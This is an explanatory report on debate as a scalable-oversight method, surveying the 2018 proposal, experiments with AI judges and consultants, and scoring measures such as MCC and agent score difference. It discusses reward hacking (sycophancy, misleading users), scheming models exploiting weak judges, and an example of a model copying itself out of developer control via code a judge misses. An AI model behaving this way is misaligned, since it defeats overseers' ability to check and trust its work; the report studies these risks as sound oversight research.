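# Debate as a test and a tool for supervising AI models whose outputs cannot be trusted

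## The problem of judging work one cannot check, and the debate game

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018 as a method for supervising AI systems. Two AI models argue against each other about a question, a judge reads the arguments, and the model that convinces the judge earns a reward. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. The method is meant for questions the judge could not settle alone. It is one of several proposals in scalable oversight, the field's name for methods of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not reliably check unaided.

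The usual way to supervise a language model is to rate its answers and train it to give answers that rate highly. The ratings come from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback and from another model in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Both methods assume that the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is no longer a safe assumption.

### A proof that nobody on the committee fully understands

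On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, the framework physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* (2026), five outside physicists examined the claim and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, but admitted that "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

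They could reach a verdict because the proof came with about a million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a mathematical argument. That check settles whether the theorem in the code follows from its premises. According to the committee's statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the hard question is whether the theorem in the code is the one OpenAI announced. At first the theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory constructed is Yang–Mills theory. The physicists had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the official statement of the prize problem excludes existence proofs of this type unless they also establish further properties of the theory.

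This is a favourable case, with a machine-readable proof and five eminent specialists to examine it. Earlier that month OpenAI had released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that it withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error had broken one argument and the construction behind two dependent papers. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so somebody has to read the rest. Outside mathematics there is usually nothing like Lean. If a model writes a research report recommending candidate molecules against a new disease, no program will confirm that the recommendation is sound.

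Supervisors who rate work they cannot check have to rely on surface features, such as whether the prose is fluent and whether the few steps they can follow look right. If the model merely knows more than the supervisor, the ratings will be noisy. Training on those ratings makes things worse, because it selects for whatever the rater gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe the usual results as sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user, all of which raters tend to score too highly. These are forms of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is given instead of doing the task well.

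Sam Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, gave a talk in 2023 titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Afterward, an audience member asked, in effect, why we don't ask the model which answer it believes and have it make an honest case for that answer, as a scientist does for a reviewer. Bowman replied that peer review works because we can assume the person arguing for a claim believes it. He did not want to assume that about language models, whose motivations may be alien to us. He compared their position to a criminal trial, where we use adversarial procedures because everyone's motives are suspect.

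### The game

The original form of debate comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. It has five steps.

1. Both models, call them Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. Alice and Bob take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
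5. Alice's gain is Bob's loss. If the judge picks Alice with probability *p*, Alice's training pushes *p* up and Bob's pushes it down.

The last step matters because opposed rewards give each model a reason to expose the other's lies. Rewarding both models whenever both are honest would require a definition of honesty, which nobody has, and two models with a shared interest could agree on a consistent pair of lies.

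The paper's running example is choosing where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side concedes that nothing further would change the judge's mind. The judge never sees a full list of considerations about beaches, temperatures and the month of the year. The complete case for an answer is a branching tree of points and counterpoints, much too large to read, and the debate follows a single path through it. The method assumes that if both debaters are strong, the path they choose is good evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game between them, without being able to assess a single move.

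The debate game rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The reasoning is that a false answer must fail somewhere, so the liar has to defend every point on which it depends, while the opponent needs to find only one that fails. Irving and colleagues want judges to award the win to a player who exposes one bad argument, even if several of the opponent's other arguments still stand. In competitive debating between humans, by contrast, a speaker loses marks for leaving points unanswered. Lying is also harder because each evasion adds a new claim that has to fit with everything else. In an informal version of the game with human players, a judge who could not see a photograph had to decide whether it showed a cat or a dog. An honest player might point to the cat's green eye. The liar, unable to admit that it is an eye, calls it a blade of grass, and then has to explain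 why there is no green just above or below it. Irving and colleagues report that lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game, though they ran no formal experiment on it.

They also imagined a debate close to the Yang–Mills case, about a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob says that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem and a definition. The debaters keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns one inference, small enough for the judge to check as a matter of logic without knowing what the terms mean. Because Alice has said where the *first* flaw is, she cannot switch to another if that claim fails.

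Woit's objection has roughly this form. He points to a sentence on page 12 of the official problem statement, which even readers who could not follow a page of the proof can look up. Whether OpenAI's construction falls under that sentence is a question for specialists, so a real debate would have to continue from there, and it is unclear whether it would ever reach a point a layman could judge. Irving and colleagues expected their example to leave readers uneasy. They treat the claim about lies as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and not in others. It requires an opponent who can find the flaw and a judge who can recognise it once it is pointed out. Later work found flawed arguments in which nobody can locate the flaw.

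### Six pixels

The 2018 paper contains one formal experiment, on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to identify a digit from a few randomly chosen non-blank pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had four or six. The debater whose digit the judge then scored higher won.

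| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change the claim | Debate, liar commits to one claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The percentages for debate are the share of images on which the honest side won. In the right-hand column, the honest side had to win nine separate games for each image, one against each possible false digit, and a single loss counted as losing the image. Most of the difference comes from making the liar commit to a digit. When the liar could leave the claim open and settle on whichever wrong digit suited the revealed pixels, and the honest player had to move first, the judge with four pixels was right 51.0% of the time, hardly better than with random pixels.

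The experiment is weak evidence about debate between language models. The debaters were search procedures that could consult the judge's scores thousands of times per move, so they didn't have to learn anything, and the pixels they revealed could not be faked. The pattern of failures is perhaps more instructive. The liar tended to succeed when claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9, because it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The paper's likely explanation is that players could reveal only non-blank pixels, so the honest player could not show the decisive evidence, such as an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink.

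Debate is for supervising models that think better than the judge. In 2018 such models hardly existed for most tasks, so the experiment instead used debaters who could see something the judge could not. Much of the later literature also substitutes this information gap for a capability gap, in which everyone has the same material but the debaters are more able than the judge. Bowman's group, for example, used long short stories that the debaters could read, while the judge saw only the excerpts they quoted. The physicists' case was roughly a capability gap, since they had all 1,147 pages.

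It is risky to apply results from debates with an information gap to debates with a capability gap, or the reverse. With an information gap, a debater can help just by quoting the right passage. Bowman noted that if a debate about a story runs long enough, the debaters will have quoted all of it, and the judge can ignore the arguments and read the story. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks once the judge may see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence rather than from checking arguments better. With a capability gap, the judge already has the problem and the proposed answer, so the debate has to help the judge recognize a flaw in them.

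### Proposer and critic

Much recent work, including that of Elasky and colleagues, uses a form of the game with unequal roles. A proposer produces an answer, a critic assesses it, and the judge decides whether it is correct. This suits tasks such as writing a program, which don't come with two rival answers to debate. Kenton and colleagues use a simple reward. They ask the judge model for eight independent verdicts, and the proposer receives the fraction *r* that are in its favour, while the critic receives 1 − *r*. If six of the eight favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

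Versions of debate differ in how freely the critic can choose its position. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the proposer, and neither model has to defend something it would not endorse. This is close to the spirit of the 2018 paper, which stressed that the game forces nobody to lie, although its own experiment assigned one side to lie to see whether honesty would win. Bowman's group also assigned sides. Whether sides are assigned affects what one compares debate with, especially when the alternative is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and nobody replies.

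"Debate" also refers to a separate family of techniques in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then take a majority vote. Elasky and colleagues rightly set these aside, because their purpose is to make a group of models more accurate. In these techniques, no weaker judge has to be convinced and no model is rewarded for exposing a mistake, so if the models share an error or a reason to mislead, the majority will probably vote for a wrong answer. Judged debate is a candidate for oversight because the supervisor makes the final decision.

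### Two senses of evaluation

Sandwiching is the standard way to test whether a supervisor has made sound judgements about work the supervisor cannot check. Elasky and colleagues trace the idea to Cotra in 2021 and to question-answering experiments by Bowman and co-workers in 2022. Experimenters pick a task that experts can do and non-experts cannot. The non-experts work on it with help from a model, using the method under test, and the experimenters judge the method by how close the non-experts come to the experts' performance. GPQA, a set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics that Bowman presented in 2023 as a future testbed for debate, fits this design well because another specialist in the same subfield can answer the questions, while a scientist from a different field does poorly even with plenty of time and a search engine.

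In many debate experiments, a weaker model stands in for the non-expert, and an answer key that only the experimenters can see stands in for the expert. This requires tasks whose answers somebody already knows, and suitable tasks are running out. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks for tasks still hard enough to use and found that most of the benchmarks were either saturated or had unreliable labels.

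"Evaluation" therefore has two senses in this field, which are easily confused. Researchers evaluate debate itself when they run it on questions with known answers and count how often the verdict is right. A developer evaluates a model *by* debate when there are no known answers and the verdict becomes the grade, either as a reward in training or as a reason to accept a piece of work. Kenton and colleagues keep the two senses separate within a single experiment. In their debate runs, they train the models only on the judge's verdicts and use the known answers to the mathematics problems only to measure whether those verdicts stay accurate. They say that anyone who had such answers for real work would use them directly instead of relying on a judge.

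A good score on questions with known answers is only indirect evidence that debate can be used to grade work without them, because the two kinds of material may differ. Bowman named this as a large open question for his own programme, which would train judges on topics where the answers can be looked up and then rely on those judges where they cannot. Grading also creates a problem that a one-off test does not, since models trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to exploit any errors the judge makes regularly.

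Few of debate's proponents expect it to work indefinitely. Bowman worried that for some questions the simplest correct argument may be too complex for any human judge, and that people may have blind spots that no amount of training removes, in which case, he said, "We shouldn't rely on it." He wanted a small group of highly trained judges to use debate as a last resort, or as a way to verify safety and check other methods. A 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and co-workers gives some quantitative support for expecting debate to become less reliable. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate did best at a given difference in skill between the overseer and the system being overseen, but success fell in all four games as that system grew stronger.

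Debate might give sound verdicts on at least some of the work of current models but stop doing so for stronger ones, possibly without any visible sign. If so, what can a developer use it for in the meantime, and how would anyone know when to stop relying on it?

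## How a debate test is built and scored

A developer who plans to rely on debate for a while needs a test that would show if it were failing. The test is scored by counting correct verdicts against an answer key, but experimenters have to settle half a dozen details first. One of these, the choice of what to compare debate with, can determine whether the same set of transcripts looks like a success.

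### Questions, wrong answers and the gap

Most tests use questions with two possible answers, so that a judge who guesses is right half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, built nine tasks this way from existing question sets, usually by keeping the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. Mathematics problems for schoolchildren come without wrong answers, so Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, had a language model write them. They told the model to avoid solutions that look odd or end in an absurd result, such as a person with a negative height, because a judge could reject those without following the mathematics. If the judge can spot the wrong answer at a glance, debate can't help, and a test that finds no benefit is evidence that the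 questions were too easy, not that debate doesn't work.

Elasky and colleagues have proposers write their own answers and grade those answers automatically. On 976 programming problems, an answer is right if the program passes a set of tests. On 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to infer a rule from example grids, an answer is right if it exactly matches a hidden grid. Because the proposers write the answers, the wrong ones are mistakes that a strong model really makes, as they would be in actual supervision. But the share of wrong answers then depends on the model, which complicates the scoring. This kind of grading also checks only the final answer, so in the 2026 training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as right.

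The experimenters must also create a gap between the debaters and the judge. They often create an information gap by hiding a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) both did this with stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and checked that the debaters' quotations were genuine. Experimenters usually create a capability gap by picking a stronger model for the debaters than for the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues added a gap in tools by giving some debaters a calculator that the judge lacked.

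Studies differ in how they measure the debater's advantage over the judge and in how large that advantage is. Elasky and colleagues measured it by having both models solve the tasks alone. In one pairing, the debater solved 62.5% of the puzzles and the judge 12.5%. In another, on programming, the debater scored 73.7% and the judge 65.2%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on general leaderboards instead, which they acknowledge is a limited measure. Measuring on the task itself seems clearly better, since a model that is stronger in general may not be stronger on the questions being debated. The model that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 was at first slightly worse than its judge at solving the mathematics problems and overtook it only after some training. When the same model plays judge and debater,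 as in part of the 2024 study, there is no capability gap, and the result has little bearing on oversight.

### Sides, turns, rounds and order

If the experimenters assign the sides, they know that one debater is defending the truth and the other a falsehood. But developers have trained today's models to be honest, which may make them poor liars. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues lists this as a limitation. Poor liars would make debate look better than it is. Carro and colleagues worried that two truthful models would drift towards one position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to argue from a fixed general stance on the topic.

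Letting models choose which answer to defend is closer to how a developer would use debate. In what Kenton and colleagues call open debate, one debater defends the answer it would give by itself and the other has to oppose it. They looked up which answer the model gave when asked directly and relabelled debates they had already run, so none of the debaters had actually chosen an answer. Elasky and colleagues go further by letting the critic agree with the proposer.

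In simultaneous debate, neither debater sees what the other is writing in the current round. In sequential debate, the second speaker can answer the first and gets the last word. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns because their earlier work found that sequential turns can bias the judge towards the second speaker. Neither the 2024 study nor the benchmark trial of Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a significant difference between the two formats.

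The number of rounds also had no significant effect in either the 2024 study, which compared one round with three, or the benchmark trial, which compared two turns with four. These results are only weak evidence against the theory of debate, in which the debaters need several exchanges to narrow a long proof down to a single line. A school mathematics problem has little to narrow down, so it is a poor test of the cases for which debate was designed, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that the original theory promises a benefit from longer debates only on harder problems.

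The order in which the judge sees the two answers also matters, because AI judges often favour the answer in a particular position. Khan and colleagues recommended presenting every question twice with the order reversed, which doubles the cost. Carro and colleagues did so, turning 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. When Kenton and colleagues tried it, mean accuracy did not change significantly, and they concluded that randomising the order is enough. Some control for order is necessary, because a judge that favours the first answer would score too well if the correct answer always came first. According to their 2024 paper, Khan and colleagues had used that order in all their single-order runs.

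### What to compare debate with

A judge who is right 80% of the time after a debate may have been just as accurate before it. Tests therefore usually compare debate with conditions that each remove part of it, and the difference in the judge's performance shows how much that part contributed.

| Condition | What the judge has | What the comparison with debate isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question alone | What the judge gains from any help at all |
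| Direct answering with the hidden text | The question and the full text | How much is lost by having debaters select the evidence |
| Openings-only consultancy | The question and a proposed answer | What argument of any sort adds to reading the answer |
| Consultancy, side assigned | One model's case for an answer chosen by coin toss | The presence of the other side |
| Open consultancy | One model's case for the answer it chose | The opponent, when nobody has to lie |
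| Two independent consultants | Two models' answers and arguments, with no critic | The criticism, as opposed to the extra computation |

In a proposer-critic test, direct answering is a poor measure of the judge's unaided performance. If the judge model writes the program itself, its success rate measures how hard the problem is, but in the debate it has to assess a program it did not write. Elasky and colleagues therefore use openings-only consultancy as the measure of unaided performance, and regard it as the nearest thing to plain RLAIF. They also added a condition with two consultants, because a debate uses more computation than a consultancy and any second model might have helped. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not close the gap to debate. They have not run this control on the puzzles.

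Carro and colleagues ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before the debate and again after it, rather than testing direct answering in a separate condition. They do this to study prior beliefs, which the hidden-text experiments could not do because, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge, judges who know nothing about a story start without an opinion. Carro's group chose obscure scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half the judges to start out wrong, which lets them count how many judges a debate corrects and how many it misleads. However, people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, so the method could understate the effect of debate on an undecided judge.

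Consultancy is the most disputed comparison. Michael and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate, with a judge who may question the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same situation as the judge, and this describes most current use of AI. In the original version, however, a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or wrong answer.

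### The coin-toss consultant

A judge would do badly with such a consultant because half the time the judge hears only the case for a false answer, made by a more capable model. Suppose the judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. The judge will then be right in 90% of the cases where the consultant argues for the right answer and in 10% of the others, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in Khan's experiments accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Almost any method that let the judge hear both sides would do better. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy on every task, but they called consultancy a weak baseline for this reason.

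Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposed a stronger form of consultancy, in which the consultant picks a side and justifies it. The judge estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and the estimate becomes the consultant's reward in training. After training, the supervisor accepts whichever side the consultant picks.

Roger argues that the training makes it safe to trust the choice of a model that may be scheming if the best case for the right answer convinces the judge more than the best case for the wrong one. A model rewarded for being convincing will then choose the right answer whatever its motives. Ordinary consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance. If the two cases are equally convincing, a hostile consultant that chooses its side can argue for the wrong answer every time, while one whose side is assigned by coin toss leaves the supervisor with 50%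 accuracy. Roger replies that a supervisor who knew the two cases were equally convincing should not be consulting AI models on that question.

Roger also argues that open consultancy can beat debate when true arguments are only slightly more convincing on average and the judge's reaction to each argument varies widely and unpredictably. A single debate is then close to a coin toss, because the variation is much larger than the difference. The open consultant can't predict the variation either, so it does best by always choosing the right side. This result assumes that seeing two arguments together doesn't change how convincing each one is. A commenter on Roger's post objected that the whole purpose of debate is to change how convincing they are. A layman might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational one day and a plausible argument that it is irrational on another, but would have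 to choose if he saw both together. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable models, but thought it was an empirical question how capable they would have to be.

A researcher who had used the coin toss in experiments replied to Roger that its purpose was to start every method at the same 50% accuracy, so that any improvement must come from information the judge obtained. It was never meant as a way of getting answers. If the consultant may choose which answer to defend and is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% by always agreeing, without supervising anything. Roger accepted the coin toss as a tool for debugging debate, but not as the alternative that a supervisor would actually consider.

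That distinction seems right, and it determines which comparison matters for interim use. Without a critic, a developer would ask the model for its answer and its reasons, so debate has to do better than that. Doing better than a consultant forced to lie half the time is a much smaller achievement, though failing to do so would count heavily against debate.

Researchers have tested only a milder version of open consultancy than Roger's. Kenton and colleagues did no training and scored the judge's verdict instead of the consultant's choice, a difference that Roger pointed out in the Alignment Forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Elasky and colleagues, who use open consultancy as their main baseline, also score the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, the consultant chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the questions without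 a hidden text and 71% of those with images. Open consultancy removes the unfairness of the coin toss, but it makes accuracy alone a poor score, because a judge who always agreed with the consultant would have matched those figures. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) therefore want researchers to check whether an oversight method does better than deferring to the model.

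### Scoring the judge

Four counts describe a judge who accepts or rejects proposed answers. Write TP for right answers accepted, FN for right answers rejected, FP for wrong answers accepted and TN for wrong answers rejected. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on the right answers and on the wrong ones, and then averages the two scores, giving each the same weight however many answers are in it:

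F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = the mean of the two

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

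Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. Judge A accepts all of them. Judge B accepts 54 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so TP = 54, FN = 6, FP = 10 and TN = 30. Accuracy is 60% for A and 84% for B. A's F1 is 120/160 = 0.75 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones, which it never catches, so its macro-F1 is 0.375. B's F1 scores are 108/124 = 0.87 and 60/76 = 0.79, for a macro-F1 of about 0.83. B's MCC is (1,620 − 60) / √(64 × 60 × 40 × 36), or about 0.66. A's MCC is zero divided by zero, which by convention counts as 0.

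So far, judge B scores better than judge A on every measure. Now suppose the model improves until 90% of its answers are right, but A still accepts every answer, and B still accepts nine in ten of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones.

| | A, 60% of answers right | B, 60% right | A, 90% right | B, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 84% | 90% | 88.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.375 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
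| MCC | 0 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.53 |

Judge A now has the higher accuracy despite doing no judging. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because judges in a consultancy tend to agree with the proposer, and accuracy would reward them for it. Kenton and colleagues chose MCC for similar reasons in the 2026 training study. They track MCC during training and treat a fall as the sign of reward hacking.

The table also shows a weakness of both alternatives, macro-F1 and MCC. B's scores on them fall when wrong answers become rarer, even though B judges exactly as well as before. If MCC falls during training, part of the fall could therefore be due to the model getting better. This effect should be small in the 2026 experiments, where the share of the model's answers that were right rose from roughly two thirds to about three quarters. Over that range, the MCC of a judge like B would fall by only about 0.02.

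Researchers who train models on debate verdicts need one more measure, this time of the trained model rather than of the judge. Performance gap recovered expresses debate's improvement over a baseline as a share of the greatest improvement one could hope for:

performance gap recovered = (result with debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

To set the ceiling, Kenton and colleagues trained a model directly on the answer key. At its best, it got 77.30% of new problems right. The model trained by a judge without a critic reached 72.63%, and the one trained by debate reached 74.74%. Debate recovered 2.11 points of a possible 4.67, or 45%. That percentage is best read next to the raw figures, because the gain is only about two points and the gap is so narrow that a half-point change in debate's score would move the percentage by about eleven points.

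### A benchmark for oversight methods

The measures so far score a judge's verdicts. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this is the wrong thing to compare when the methods differ. What matters for alignment, in their view, is whether a method makes honesty pay. They call the model under supervision the agent, and ask how much better it does by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. The benchmark runs each question both ways. Let p(true) be the probability the judge gives the true answer when the agent has argued for it, and p(false) the probability the judge gives the false answer when the agent has argued for *that*. The agent score difference is

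ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

A positive ASD means the method rewards truth more than falsehood. In the paper's example, the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, so the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations.

Comparing judges by their accuracy is misleading because the result depends on how the consultant is assumed to behave. With the same numbers, the judge's average confidence in the truth is 60% (the mean of 0.8 and 0.4) if a coin toss assigns the side, but 80% if the consultant always chooses the truth. The judge and the reward for lying are the same in both cases. We can't settle which assumption to use by observing today's models, because a model with something to hide may behave differently.

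The researchers illustrate this with a method they call OpenTrust, in which the agent picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In their test on a sample of mathematics problems, the agent picked the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so even a weak judge would appear very accurate. But the agent would have earned the same reward by lying, so the ASD is zero. The researchers also object to using the judge's unaided accuracy as the baseline when a text is hidden from the judge, because the unaided judge then has less information and any method that passes some on will seem to help. ASD can handle this case because an agent scored by an unaided judge earns most by repeating what the judge already believes, and that reward can be compared with the one it would earn in a debate.

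In a simultaneous debate between two copies of one model, ASD tells us nothing beyond the judge's confidence in the truth. The transcript is the same whichever debater we call the agent, so p(false) is 1 − p(true). The criticism of earlier experiments therefore applies to how they scored consultancy, not to their scores for debate.

To run a test with the accompanying Python package, SOlib, a researcher writes the new oversight method as a short program, supplies questions with an answer key, and names the models that will be agent and judge. The package instructs the agent to argue for each answer in turn and calculates the scores. It also calculates an overall score for the agent as a measure of its persuasiveness, to show whether ASD rises or falls as agents get more persuasive. This overall score assumes that an agent leans towards whichever answer brings it the greater reward, with an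 adjustable setting for how strongly.

The trial used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and five agents: two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. It replaced logarithms with squared errors, which avoids infinite scores and puts ASD on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Method | ASD | Judge's expected score (nearer 0 is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | −0.238 |
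| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | −0.341 |
| Consultancy, four variants | 0.283 to 0.367 | −0.629 to −0.545 |
| Debate, four variants | 1.366 to 1.423 | −0.158 to −0.142 |

Debate came first on both scores, but its lead over the judge alone was modest. The judge assigned the right answer a probability of about 81% without help and about 85% after a simultaneous debate. The more striking result is that consultancy scored far below the condition in which the judge reads a single argument and asks nothing. The paper concludes that asking questions exposes the judge to manipulation. That may be right, but the prompts also differed. The consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the agents who wrote a single argument had the same instructions as the debaters, which lack that sentence. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the questions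 from the effect of the instructions.

The paper also reports that ASD rose with persuasiveness in debate, and takes this as a sign that debate will keep rewarding honesty as models improve. But ASD rose much more steeply for the single argument, and for consultancy the four trends pointed in different directions. Each trend is based on only five agents, so these results are weak evidence.

### Is it a standard?

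Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues presented the benchmark as a poster at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The following year's debate studies did not use it to score their debates. Carro and colleagues cite it as an example of giving debaters tools, but score by accuracy. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 and do not cite it, and Kenton and colleagues use MCC. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) take a different approach to whether oversight keeps up with stronger models, relating success in each oversight game to the general ability of the models playing it.

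One practical reason for the neglect may be that ASD needs an agent that will argue for either answer on command. That suits debates with assigned sides, but in much of the recent work proposers write their own answers. It also means that the dishonest debater in the test is a model instructed to lie, so all the results depend, according to the paper, on today's models being able to imitate a misaligned one reasonably well.

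The idea behind the measure would also work with proposers and critics. The score would be the rate at which a judge accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For judge B in the example above, this is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, whether 60% or 90% of the answers are right. For judge A it is zero. Any study that publishes its four counts already provides the data to calculate this score, and the rest could easily do the same. It would be harder for researchers to agree on the tasks and on the size of the gap between debaters and judge. Until they do, scores from different studies will not be comparable, even if they are calculated with the same formula.

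An average can also hide the failures that matter most. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses and that lets a model copy itself out of its developer's control. They suggest that future work look at a method's worst scores as well as its mean. A developer deciding when to stop using debate would need to watch those worst scores, but a test of 100 questions cannot measure them.

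## When debate helps an AI judge

In most tests of debate, researchers explain the game to the models in a prompt instead of training them to debate. This takes much less compute, and it lets researchers check first whether the arguments help the judge at all. The results have ranged from large gains to none.

### From hidden texts to visible ones

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reported an early success. The AI judge had to answer questions about stories it could not read. It was right 48% of the time by itself, 54% after a consultancy and 76% after a debate. A judge who could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed nearly two thirds of the gap between judging alone and judging with the story.

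The researchers also varied how persuasive the arguments were by having one model write up to 16 drafts of each argument and another pick the most convincing. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as the consultants did. Extra skill helped the debater with the true answer more than the one with the false answer, as one would expect if lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, these results relied on verified quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a liar could have made up a different story and the judge would have had no way of knowing.

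In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when no text is hidden from the judge. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, which took about five million calls to language models. On the three tasks with a hidden text, judges again answered more accurately with debate than alone, though less accurately than judges who could read the text. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science questions, debate gave judges somewhat weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. The researchers suggested that this might be partly because developers train models to answer questions but seldom to weigh two sides of an argument.

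One result from that study was more encouraging. When a consultant chose its own answer, the judge was equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong. When the model had an opponent, the judge followed its right choices slightly less often and its wrong choices much less often. So even without a hidden text, having an opponent helped the judge reject wrong answers.

### Five pairs of models

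Elasky and colleagues followed up in May 2026 with stronger models and harder tasks, again hiding nothing from the judge. The proposer writes a program to solve a programming-contest problem from CodeContests+ or fills in the grid of an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The critic, a second copy of the same model, declares whether it agrees. They then argue for two rounds before the weaker judge gives its verdict.

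The table shows how often each model solves the tasks alone and how much better the judge does after a debate than after an open consultancy. The gain is in macro-F1 points, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Debater / judge | Task | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
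| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

The researchers estimate that three pairs gained about 7 to 16 points. The low end of that range is for the larger Qwen pair, where they prefer the 7.3-point estimate they got with a simpler judge prompt to a higher one. Two pairs showed no detectable gain, though they could have gained up to about three to five points.

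### Fewer wrong answers accepted

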